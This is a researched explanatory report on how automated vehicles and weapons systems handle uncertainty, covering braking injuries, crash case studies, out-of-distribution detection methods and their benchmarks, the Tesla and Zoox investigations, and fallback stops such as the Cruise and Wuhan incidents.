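Hard braking can injure people even when nothing hits the car. In September 2026, SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reported at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving in test cars run by Waymo and by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The injuries included whiplash and sprains. The figures come from US workplace safety data that the news site TechCrunch obtained.

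Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Aggressive braking caused most of them. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

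The total can't give an injury rate without the number of miles driven or hard stops made. Some of the stops may also have prevented a collision. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four areas. It counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and it doesn't show whether cautious braking accounts for the difference. Still, the injuries show that false alarms can hurt people as well as annoy them, and a standing passenger in a driverless bus would be at greater risk than a belted test driver.

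### Boxes beside the road

Caution can also stop a vehicle. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for harmless objects that would make a vehicle's planning software give up a normal manoeuvre. They wrote down situations in which the planner should carry on, such as when every added object is off the road. Their program, PlanFuzz, then moved boxes, bicycles and other vehicles in simulated scenes, keeping the changes that brought the planner closer to giving up.

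The team tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Apollo, and found nine flaws. Seven could stop the vehicle permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. In simulation, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles completely off the road kept a vehicle stopped on an empty road or at an empty junction.

One of the flaws was in Apollo and came from adding up safety margins. The software moved each edge of the lane inwards to stay 0.4 metres from any stationary object. If the remaining width was less than the car's 2.11 metres, it marked the lane as blocked. Suppose a lane is 2.7 metres wide and a box stands 5 centimetres outside it on each side. The boxes are 2.8 metres apart, so the car would fit with about 34 centimetres to spare on each side. But the margins leave only 2.0 metres, so the car stops.

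The planner had correct information about the boxes but had no option between driving normally and treating the lane as blocked. A margin of 0.4 metres makes sense at 40 mph, but a car at walking pace could safely pass with less. Wan and colleagues tested versions from 2022 or earlier, so those flaws may be gone, but any planner with fixed margins can have the same problem.

### The case for filtering

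Designers can use the same cost rule to justify filtering out unidentified objects. Most radar returns from stationary objects come from things like bridges, signs, manhole covers and crash barriers. If one such return in a million comes from a real obstacle in the lane, *p* is 0.0001 per cent, far below the threshold for slowing. If a car receives 1,000 of these returns in an hour, slowing for each one would cost about 100 units, while ignoring them all would have an expected cost of 1.

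Filtering also keeps a safety system in use. A driver whose car brakes at every bridge will probably switch the system off, and then it can't help with a real hazard. Uber's one-second action suppression was another attempt to avoid needless braking.

Many driver-assistance radars filter objects by speed. Radar measures how fast an object is approaching from the shift in the frequency of its echo. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s and an object straight ahead is approaching at 30 m/s, the object must be stationary. Older radars measure height poorly, so a sign above the road and a lorry stopped on it can produce similar echoes. Their software therefore discards many stationary returns, or gives them little weight unless a camera confirms them. It can keep tracking a car that brakes to a halt because it has already recorded the car moving, but it may discard a vehicle that was stationary when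 the radar first detected it.

Requiring two sensors to agree before a car brakes reduces false alarms but causes the car to miss more hazards. Suppose a radar and a camera each miss 10 per cent of hazards and each raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless scenes, and that their errors are independent. If the car treats every disagreement as harmless and brakes only when both sensors detect a hazard, false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent, but missed hazards rise to 19 per cent. If it treats every disagreement as a hazard and brakes when either sensor detects one, missed hazards fall to 1 per cent, but false alarms rise to about 2 per cent.

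### A fire engine in the lane

On 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle on a freeway in Culver City, California, with Autopilot on. A fire engine stood diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front moved right to go round it. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reports that, with no vehicle to follow, the Tesla's cruise control accelerated from 21 mph towards the 80 mph the driver had set. The car detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact, sounded a warning, and hit the fire engine at 31 mph. Nobody reported an injury.

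The car's emergency braking did not activate. Tesla told investigators that the braking system needed the radar and camera to agree, and that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent a classification. The NTSB says stationary objects are challenging for driver assistance in general, but it doesn't establish that the radar discarded the fire engine's echo. The camera data were not available, so the crash is an example of what late detection can lead to, but it is unclear which filter caused the delay. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, his use of it against Tesla's guidance, and a design that let him disengage from driving.

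When the Tesla's cruise control lost the vehicle it was following, it treated the road as clear and sped up. If it had held its speed at 21 mph for a few seconds instead, the car would have hit the fire engine with less than half the energy, even without identifying it. In slow traffic, waiting would have delayed the car by almost nothing. The car also had room to stop if the software had identified the fire engine in time. It covered roughly 35 metres in the last three seconds before the crash, and a car travelling at 21 mph can stop in about 12 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay.

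### When "hazard" is the dangerous label

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot air defence system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and the Patriot's crew fired in self-defence. The board of inquiry's findings appear in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

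Part of the reason was that the Patriot battery received no reply when it queried the Tornado's identification system. Military aircraft carry this system, called IFF for "identification friend or foe", to reply automatically to radio queries. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure that produced no cockpit warning. The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all Coalition aircraft used.

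To become a target, the aircraft had to match a missile's flight profile as well as be silent. The criteria for a match were very broad because the designers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The base rate matters here as much as it does for radar echoes from bridges. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile fit the profile, and 2 per cent of the aircraft fail to reply. The battery would find 20 silent aircraft and one silent missile, so a silent track would be a missile only about 5 per cent of the time. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, the crew should fire only when the track has a more than 50 per cent chance of being a missile.

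The crew had about a minute to decide, and the board judged that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The problem therefore lay largely in their rules, and it wasn't confined to one crew. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. On 25 March, a US F-16 fired on the radar of a Patriot battery that had targeted it.

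Treating an unknown object as a hazard is cautious for a car because the car responds by braking, which it can reverse. For the Patriot, the response was to launch a missile, which cannot be undone. Treating an unknown object as a hazard can also be dangerous on the road if the software responds by swerving into the next lane.

### Expected cost and the worst case

Unlike the cost rule, worst-case reasoning does not weight outcomes by their probability. The car takes the action whose worst outcome has the lowest cost. In the original example, the worst outcome has a cost of 1,000 if the car continues, 200.1 if it slows, and 1 if it brakes hard. The car would therefore brake hard for every object that could conceivably be dangerous, including a leaf.

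The worst-case rule is useful because it doesn't require *p*, but it does require a complete list of outcomes, and the answer can change when someone adds one. If the list includes a lorry that is following too closely to stop, the worst outcome of hard braking might also be a loss of 1,000, and slowing becomes the best choice. The Patriot's criteria were designed for the worst case of only one of the two possible mistakes, failing to engage a missile. They covered missiles from all over the world but gave too little protection to a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

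Calculating expected cost requires both the costs and a reasonably accurate *p*. Errors in *p* matter when the thresholds are very small. If the true probability is 0.05 per cent and the software estimates 0.005 per cent, the car continues when it should slow, and the expected cost rises from 0.2 to 0.5. However, another advantage of having slowing as a third action is that it is the best choice over a 36-fold range of probabilities, so the estimate can be quite rough near the middle of that range.

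A compromise is to estimate a range for *p* and choose the action with the lowest expected loss at the upper end. If engineers can show only that *p* lies between 0.001 and 0.3 per cent, the car should slow, because at 0.3 per cent the expected loss is 0.7 for slowing, 1 for braking hard and 3 for continuing. This is more cautious than using a single best guess, but it doesn't make the car brake hard for leaves. It also gives engineers a reason to collect evidence, because lowering the upper limit removes some needless slowing.

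### The probability for something new

Engineers would need a lot of evidence to justify driving on. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 670 harmless encounters with one kind of object, and no dangerous ones, to show that *p* is below 0.45 per cent and that the car needn't brake hard. They would need 24,000 to show that *p* is below 0.0125 per cent and that the car needn't even slow. For an object that nobody has recorded before, *n* is zero and the rule gives no limit on *p*.

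Engineers can estimate the probability that an unidentified object is dangerous by averaging over a pool of such objects, but the estimate depends on which objects they include. If most are plastic bags, the estimate will be low, and the car will use it even when the object ahead is a ladder.

The classifier's own score isn't a good substitute. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule, which uses one threshold for all classes, doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which improved results on remote-sensing images. This can correct for a class whose scores are less reliable, but engineers have to set the thresholds using examples of known classes, so it offers little help with an object that belongs to none of those classes.

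*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx et al., 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject an input. The model may be unable to choose reliably between answers, for example because the classes overlap (ambiguity rejection), or the input may be too different from the training data (novelty rejection). Chow's rule deals with ambiguity. If the delivery robot's classifier scores a fallen black umbrella at 0.97 for "shadow", the rule accepts that answer because the score is high, even though the classifier was never trained on umbrellas. Catching the error requires a separate test of how closely the image resembles the training data.

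Even a perfect novelty test would not determine *p*, because novelty and danger are different properties. A new pushchair design and a new carrier bag design may be equally unlike anything in the training data, but only the pushchair might have a child in it.

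## How can a system tell that it does not understand its input?

A car can slow down for an unfamiliar object only if its software detects that the object is unfamiliar. The software usually does this with a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the main system can still be trusted. Researchers call input unlike a model's training data "out-of-distribution".

The term "out-of-distribution" covers several different problems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training images may include too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose training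 settings for the best overall score. This third case is the hardest for a monitor to catch because the sign closely resembles the training data.

### Why a classifier can be confident about nonsense

A neural network that classifies images first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

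The result looks like a probability, but it depends only on the differences between the logits. Suppose the delivery robot's classifier sees a real shadow and then a fallen black umbrella:

| Input | Logits for shadow, puddle and hole | Softmax score for "shadow" | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 9, 5, 4.5 | 0.97 | −9.03 |
| Umbrella | 2, −2, −2.5 | 0.97 | −2.03 |

The umbrella gets much lower logits for every class, which suggests that it fits none of them well. Softmax discards this information, because "shadow" still leads the other two classes by the same margins.

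Training does little to prevent this. It rewards the network for giving the right class a high score on each training image, and it includes no images whose right answer is "none of these".

In 2019, Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of network gives a confidence score close to 1 for inputs far enough from the training data, in nearly every direction. These networks are built from linear pieces, so their logits grow roughly in proportion to the distance once an input is far from the data. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits gives a score of 0.73. Ten times further out, the gap is about 10 and the score is about 0.99995.

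### Detectors that use the network's own outputs

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the highest softmax score falls below a threshold. Like Chow's rule, it would miss the umbrella.

An energy score keeps the information that softmax discards. The energy is

*E* = −ln Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ),

and a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. In the table, the umbrella's energy is 7 units above the shadow's, so a threshold of −5 would separate them. The method needs no retraining and almost no extra computing. It doesn't solve the problem that Hein and colleagues described, however, because logits that grow with distance also make the energy lower, as if the input were very familiar.

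Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before the logits. Engineers record the average features *μ* of each class in training, and the monitor measures how far a new input's features *f* are from the nearest average. The Mahalanobis distance,

*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*),

scales each difference by how much the features normally vary, which the covariance matrix Σ records. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 10, a difference of 5 is suspicious in the first but ordinary in the second. This works only if the features record what is unusual. A network that has learned to separate shadows from puddles and holes may keep darkness and shininess and ignore the umbrella's ribs, in which case the umbrella's features land among the shadows.

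### Ensembles and reconstruction

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar images but may give different answers on unfamiliar ones.

The average score of several neural networks doesn't show whether they disagree. If one network gives 99 per cent to "shadow" and another gives 99 per cent to "hole", each class averages 50 per cent, the same as if both networks had given each class 50 per cent. The disagreement in the first case suggests a gap in what the networks learned, while the agreement in the second suggests that the image is ambiguous. Software can separate the cases by subtracting the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the individual networks' scores from the entropy of the averaged scores. The result is about 0.92 bits for the first pair and zero for the second. But running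 five networks takes roughly five times the computing power of running one, and networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake.

A reconstruction monitor uses a network that has learned to compress ordinary road images into a short code and rebuild them. The network should rebuild an unfamiliar object badly, so the monitor compares the original image with the copy and flags the parts that differ. However, a network that is good at copying may rebuild the unfamiliar object well too. Smooth images are also easy to rebuild because they contain little detail, so thick fog can produce a low reconstruction error even though it leaves the camera image with little useful information.

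### Checking against another sensor or model

A monitor can also compare sensors that work in different ways. If the radar keeps tracking a vehicle ahead after the camera has lost it, the camera's view may have worsened. Unlike the previous methods, this one doesn't depend on what a single network learned, but it still has the usual weaknesses of comparing two sensors.

Sometimes every object in a scene is familiar but the combination is strange. A car can label each object correctly and still stop for a stop sign printed on a billboard. Amine Elhafsi and colleagues at Stanford University (2023) tested a large language model on simulated scenes of this kind, including the billboard and a lorry carrying traffic lights. They turned the detected objects into text and asked the model whether anything in the scene could mislead the car.

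Newer vision-language models can take the image directly, but they are slow to generate an answer. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 20 metres while waiting one second for an answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Rohan Sinha and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the task into two stages. A fast stage turns each observation into a list of numbers and compares it with lists from earlier, uneventful operation. A slower model runs only if they differ, and it assesses whether the anomaly matters while the planner keeps a safe way out available. The fast comparison detected anomalies better than step-by-step reasoning by much larger GPT models. Neither stage can recover what the camera failed to record, and a language model that works from a list of detected objects has no information about objects the detector missed.

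### How researchers score a detector

Every detector produces a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection, often written FPR95, is the share of familiar inputs that cause an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

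An impressive AUROC can go with an unusable false-alarm rate. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the two measures correspond like this:

| AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.9975 | 1% |

Some papers call the reverse measure FPR95. When Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced the energy score for this purpose in 2020, they set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, then counted the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Replacing softmax confidence with the energy score cut the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 51 to 33 per cent.

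For road scenes, Robin Chan and colleagues published SegmentMeIfYouCan in 2021, a benchmark that scores detectors on each pixel of photographs containing things such as animals and unusual vehicles. Their tests on its 100 road-anomaly images gave these results:

| Detector | False-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | 91% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87% |
| Softmax confidence | 72% |
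| Rebuilding the image from its predicted labels | 26% |
| Classifier trained to be unsure about borrowed objects | 15% |

The ensemble and the distance method did worse than plain softmax confidence, although the reasoning behind them is more careful. The best method was trained using objects from another photo collection as examples of unfamiliar objects. By 2024, leading methods had brought the rate on this benchmark below 5 per cent.

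That is a large improvement, but counting pixels gives more weight to big objects. If a cow covers 50,000 pixels and a brick covers 200, a detector that finds the whole cow and misses the brick has caught 99.6 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels. A 5 per cent false-positive rate can also mean about 46,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a single 1280 by 720 frame. Whether the car brakes for them depends on how the software groups them into objects.

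### From one frame to an hour of driving

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per frame would be excellent on most benchmarks, but a monitor that checks 10 frames a second would then raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour.

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to require an alarm in five frames in a row. That takes half a second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres. If the errors were independent, the chance of five false alarms in a row would be 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion, and the car would have a false alarm about once in 280,000 hours.

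But successive frames show almost the same scene, so a reflection on a wet road that triggers the monitor in one frame will probably trigger it in the next. If the probability of that is 90 per cent, the 360 false frames come in about 36 episodes an hour, lasting ten frames on average. About 66 per cent of these episodes (0.9⁴) last at least five frames, so the rule still lets through about 24 false alarms an hour.

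The rule also delays or loses real detections. If its misses are independent, a monitor that detects an unfamiliar object in 95 per cent of frames has a 77 per cent chance of detecting it in all of the first five.

If the car meets one truly unfamiliar object every ten hours, there will be about 240 false alarms for each real one. Even if every such object were dangerous, only 0.4 per cent of alarms would indicate a hazard. With the costs used earlier for braking and collisions, this probability justifies slowing gently but not braking hard.

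### Why no detector can catch everything unfamiliar

Better engineering can lower these rates, but a detector's guarantees are limited unless its designers know which kinds of unfamiliar input to expect. A detector accepts some inputs and flags the rest, and it must accept nearly all familiar inputs to avoid constant false alarms. It will always miss an unfamiliar kind of input that falls entirely within the range it accepts. Lily Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method can guarantee better results than chance without an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs matter. Zhen Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that detection is learnable under some conditions and impossible under others, for instance when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

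A system can learn how probable each image is and flag the improbable ones, but this method can miss unfamiliar images. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested it in 2019 with networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks assigned higher probability densities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to pictures of animals and vehicles.

This can happen even in a simple case, such as 1,000 independent measurements that each follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The point where all of them are zero has the highest probability density. Yet real samples almost always lie between 29 and 34 units from that point, because some of the values are well away from zero, so the point is nothing like a typical sample. A featureless grey image can likewise have a high density and still be unlike ordinary images.

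In practice, developers supply the missing assumption by training with stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs, like the borrowed objects in the road benchmark. This can still help despite the proofs, since cars meet ladders and mattresses far more often than adversarially chosen patterns. But the proofs help to explain why good results with stand-ins may not hold for other unfamiliar inputs.

### When the whole view gets worse

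Fog, glare and dust affect the whole image instead of adding a strange object. According to Hodge and colleagues, fog heavier than the designers expected can cause covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their correct labels stay the same. A pedestrian in fog should still be labelled a pedestrian, but the image no longer resembles the images of pedestrians in the training data.

As visibility worsens, the object detector finds fewer objects, and the planner receives the same short list it would receive on an empty road. A separate degradation detector can look for signs such as low contrast, saturated pixels or lane markings that vanish closer to the car than they should. Its most useful output is an estimate of how far the car can see, because the planner can work out a safe speed from that distance but not from a simple "degraded" flag.

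### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

A US investigation of Tesla concerns this kind of detector. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it sent cars a software update meant to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the agency's concern that the detector fails to recognise poor visibility or to warn the driver properly.

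NHTSA began investigating Tesla's self-driving system after four crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, Fortune reported in October 2024. The agency first described the problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 18 March 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, it had narrowed this to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. It had counted nine crashes, one fatal and another causing an injury, and the investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. An engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

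In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A last-moment alert is of little use. At 70 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² travels about 144 metres before stopping. The alert has to come at least 4.6 seconds before the car would otherwise reach the obstacle, and earlier if the driver has to work out what is wrong.

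The fatal crash happened on an Arizona highway on 28 November 2023. IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) reports that a Model Y using FSD hit a 71-year-old woman who had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare, and that Tesla settled her family's lawsuit on undisclosed terms. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and started developing an update to the degradation detector the next day.

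Tesla's analysis indicated that this update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't be treated as a failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA was also about to analyse six more recent incidents. Crash data also can't show how often the detector worked, because there is no crash to investigate when it warns the driver in time.

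### Tesla's position and the questions of July 2026

Tesla argues for using cameras alone partly because sensors can contradict each other. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports messages in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told Electrek's editor that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful signal, so a car is safer without it. Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone but said that no such radar existed, and the editor replied that it did.

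Musk's argument has some merit for deciding when to brake, because a false radar echo can cause a false alarm. It is weaker for detecting when the cameras are degraded. A radar too noisy to steer by could still detect a vehicle ahead that the cameras have lost, and the software could respond with a warning instead of hard braking.

Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" method had eliminated the degradation glare caused in its cameras' performance. It also points to its overall safety record. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives Tesla's figures of one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Nobody has independently audited these figures. A closer comparison is with Teslas driven manually with active safety features on, which averaged one per 2.0 million miles.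 That reduces the advantage from ninefold to threefold. All these figures also average over every kind of weather, so a system could have a good overall record and still do badly in low sun.

On 2 July 2026, the day that NHTSA announced the end of its phantom-braking investigation, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests. Several parts of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) bear directly on how the detector works:

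- how long it takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all
- its threshold, and its counts of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms
- changes since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, with any trade-offs
- why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
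- the background to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us"

The questions about false alarms may be the most informative. If Tesla raised the threshold to stop cars from slowing for harmless shadows, the same change could have delayed warnings in real glare. The counts would show whether that happened. "Radar Saves Us" has attracted more attention, but the document isn't public, and its title alone can't support Electrek's conclusion that it almost certainly shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss.

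Tesla had until 12 August to reply to NHTSA's requests, but NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These include the requests about photon counting, false alarms, driver alerts and "Radar Saves Us". Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a further crash on 13 October, does not report an outcome.

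Tesla announced version 15 of FSD on 21 November. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims better speed handling in bad weather and a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. It hasn't defined a critical intervention or the baseline for the comparison. The notes also don't mention the degradation alert, so it is unclear whether drivers now get an earlier warning.

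### Zoox and the smoke

A car with several types of sensor can still fail to recognise a bad view. Zoox's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, yet on 20 June 2026 an empty one drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says that the smoke obscured the scene and that no cones marked it off. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote staff member, and emergency responders put out cones that closed two of the three lanes.

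Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles running the software. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) describes the defect as a failure to detect the smoke, which let the car enter an area of low visibility. The car braked late, when it was already inside that area, which suggests that it eventually reacted to something at the scene.

Zoox released new software to its whole fleet on 15 July, 25 days after the event. It could act quickly partly because it owns and operates every car. The company found no injuries and no similar events. This is only mildly reassuring, because Zoox doesn't say how often its cars had encountered heavy smoke, and a fleet of 105 may have done so very rarely.

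## When is stopping the wrong fallback?

Most automated vehicles stop when they can't drive normally, as Zoox's car did at the edge of a fire scene. A stopped car won't run into anything, but it can block the road, and other vehicles can run into it. Whether stopping is safe depends largely on where the car stops and how long it stays there.

### What the definition leaves open

Engineers call the stopped state a minimal risk condition and the way a vehicle reaches it a minimal risk manoeuvre. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), numbered ISO 23793-1, defines the condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The wording comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. The manoeuvre is meant to bring the vehicle to the safest stop it can achieve, not the quickest, and it may break traffic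 rules, for example by ending in a traffic lane. Once it starts, the system can't return to normal driving automatically.

"Minimal" means the lowest risk available at the time, which may still be high. Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that a car can complete the manoeuvre correctly and still end up in a position nobody would accept as safe.

According to an article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, SAE lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type of system failure, so the term can mean whatever the system is still able to do. A car that can only stop in its own lane then reaches a minimal risk condition every time. That removes the difference between level 3 automation, where a human must be ready to take over, and level 4, where the system must reach the condition by itself.

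The article proposes splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach with all its current faults. The expected condition is the state a working driving system would reach in the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could get to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be all the system can do, but a working system could still have driven the car to the shoulder. The system has therefore failed to reach the expected condition, even if it reached the attainable one.

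According to the article, it is hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the car, since a brake actuator could belong to either. The distinction is still worth making, because without it a manufacturer can meet the definition by building a less capable car.

### Safer stops need more sensing

ISO 23793-1 divides minimal risk manoeuvres into three types. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026) works out the sensor requirements for each type on a motorway with the shoulder on the right.

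| Type | What the car does | What it has to detect | Sensor loss that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Brakes without steering along the lane | Traffic ahead and behind | None, but it becomes riskier without lidar and radar |
| 2. In-lane stop | Brakes and follows its lane | The same, plus lane markings | Front camera |
| 3. Road-shoulder stop | Changes lane and stops outside the traffic | The same, plus traffic alongside, the shoulder and any barriers | Front or right-hand camera, or both lidar and radar on the right |

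Stopping out of traffic takes more information than any other kind of stop, so a sensor failure tends to rule it out first. The remaining ways of stopping can be poor. For example, a car braking at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s (56 mph) travels 78 metres before it stops. If it holds a straight line while the road curves with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up about 6 metres off course, well outside its lane.

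The paper's remedy is to make pessimistic assumptions about the areas that the car can no longer sense. If lidar and radar both fail at the front, the software places an imaginary stationary object where it last detected the vehicle ahead, or 200 metres away if it had detected none. If they fail at the rear, it assumes a vehicle is approaching at the speed limit. In one simulation, a car travelling at 25 m/s lost its forward lidar and radar while a faster vehicle approached from behind. The first car eased off the brakes three times to give that vehicle room, and stopped 1.3 metres short of the imaginary object.

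This is a sensible use of partial information, but the margin was small. The software also received exact information from the simulation about which sensors had failed, which real cars may lack.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, but hit and ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

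Exponent, the engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is reasonable after a side impact, but a car should stay where it is when someone may be under it. The software briefly detected the woman's legs in a side camera's view, but did not classify or track her after the impact.

The car used the kind of fallback that ISO's scheme ranks highest, and it did more harm than the most basic kind of stop would have done. The software had in effect treated a person it could no longer detect as absent, as the Washington Metro's system did with the stationary train near Fort Totten. A rule that keeps the car still until the missing person is accounted for would have prevented the dragging. Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after a minor scrape, but that is a minor problem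 by comparison. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they respond after a collision.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping across Wuhan and stayed where they were when they should probably have moved. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. The cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

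Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. The doors opened, but many passengers were afraid to get out. One man spent nearly two hours in a car on an elevated road with lorries speeding past, and his calls for help kept cutting off, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*.

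The cause remains unconfirmed. Police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure", and customer service staff told passengers it was a network problem. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), said without naming a source that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk stop on the spot. Baidu had still not published the cause or its repairs by 5 September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), although the service had reopened in some outer districts in August.

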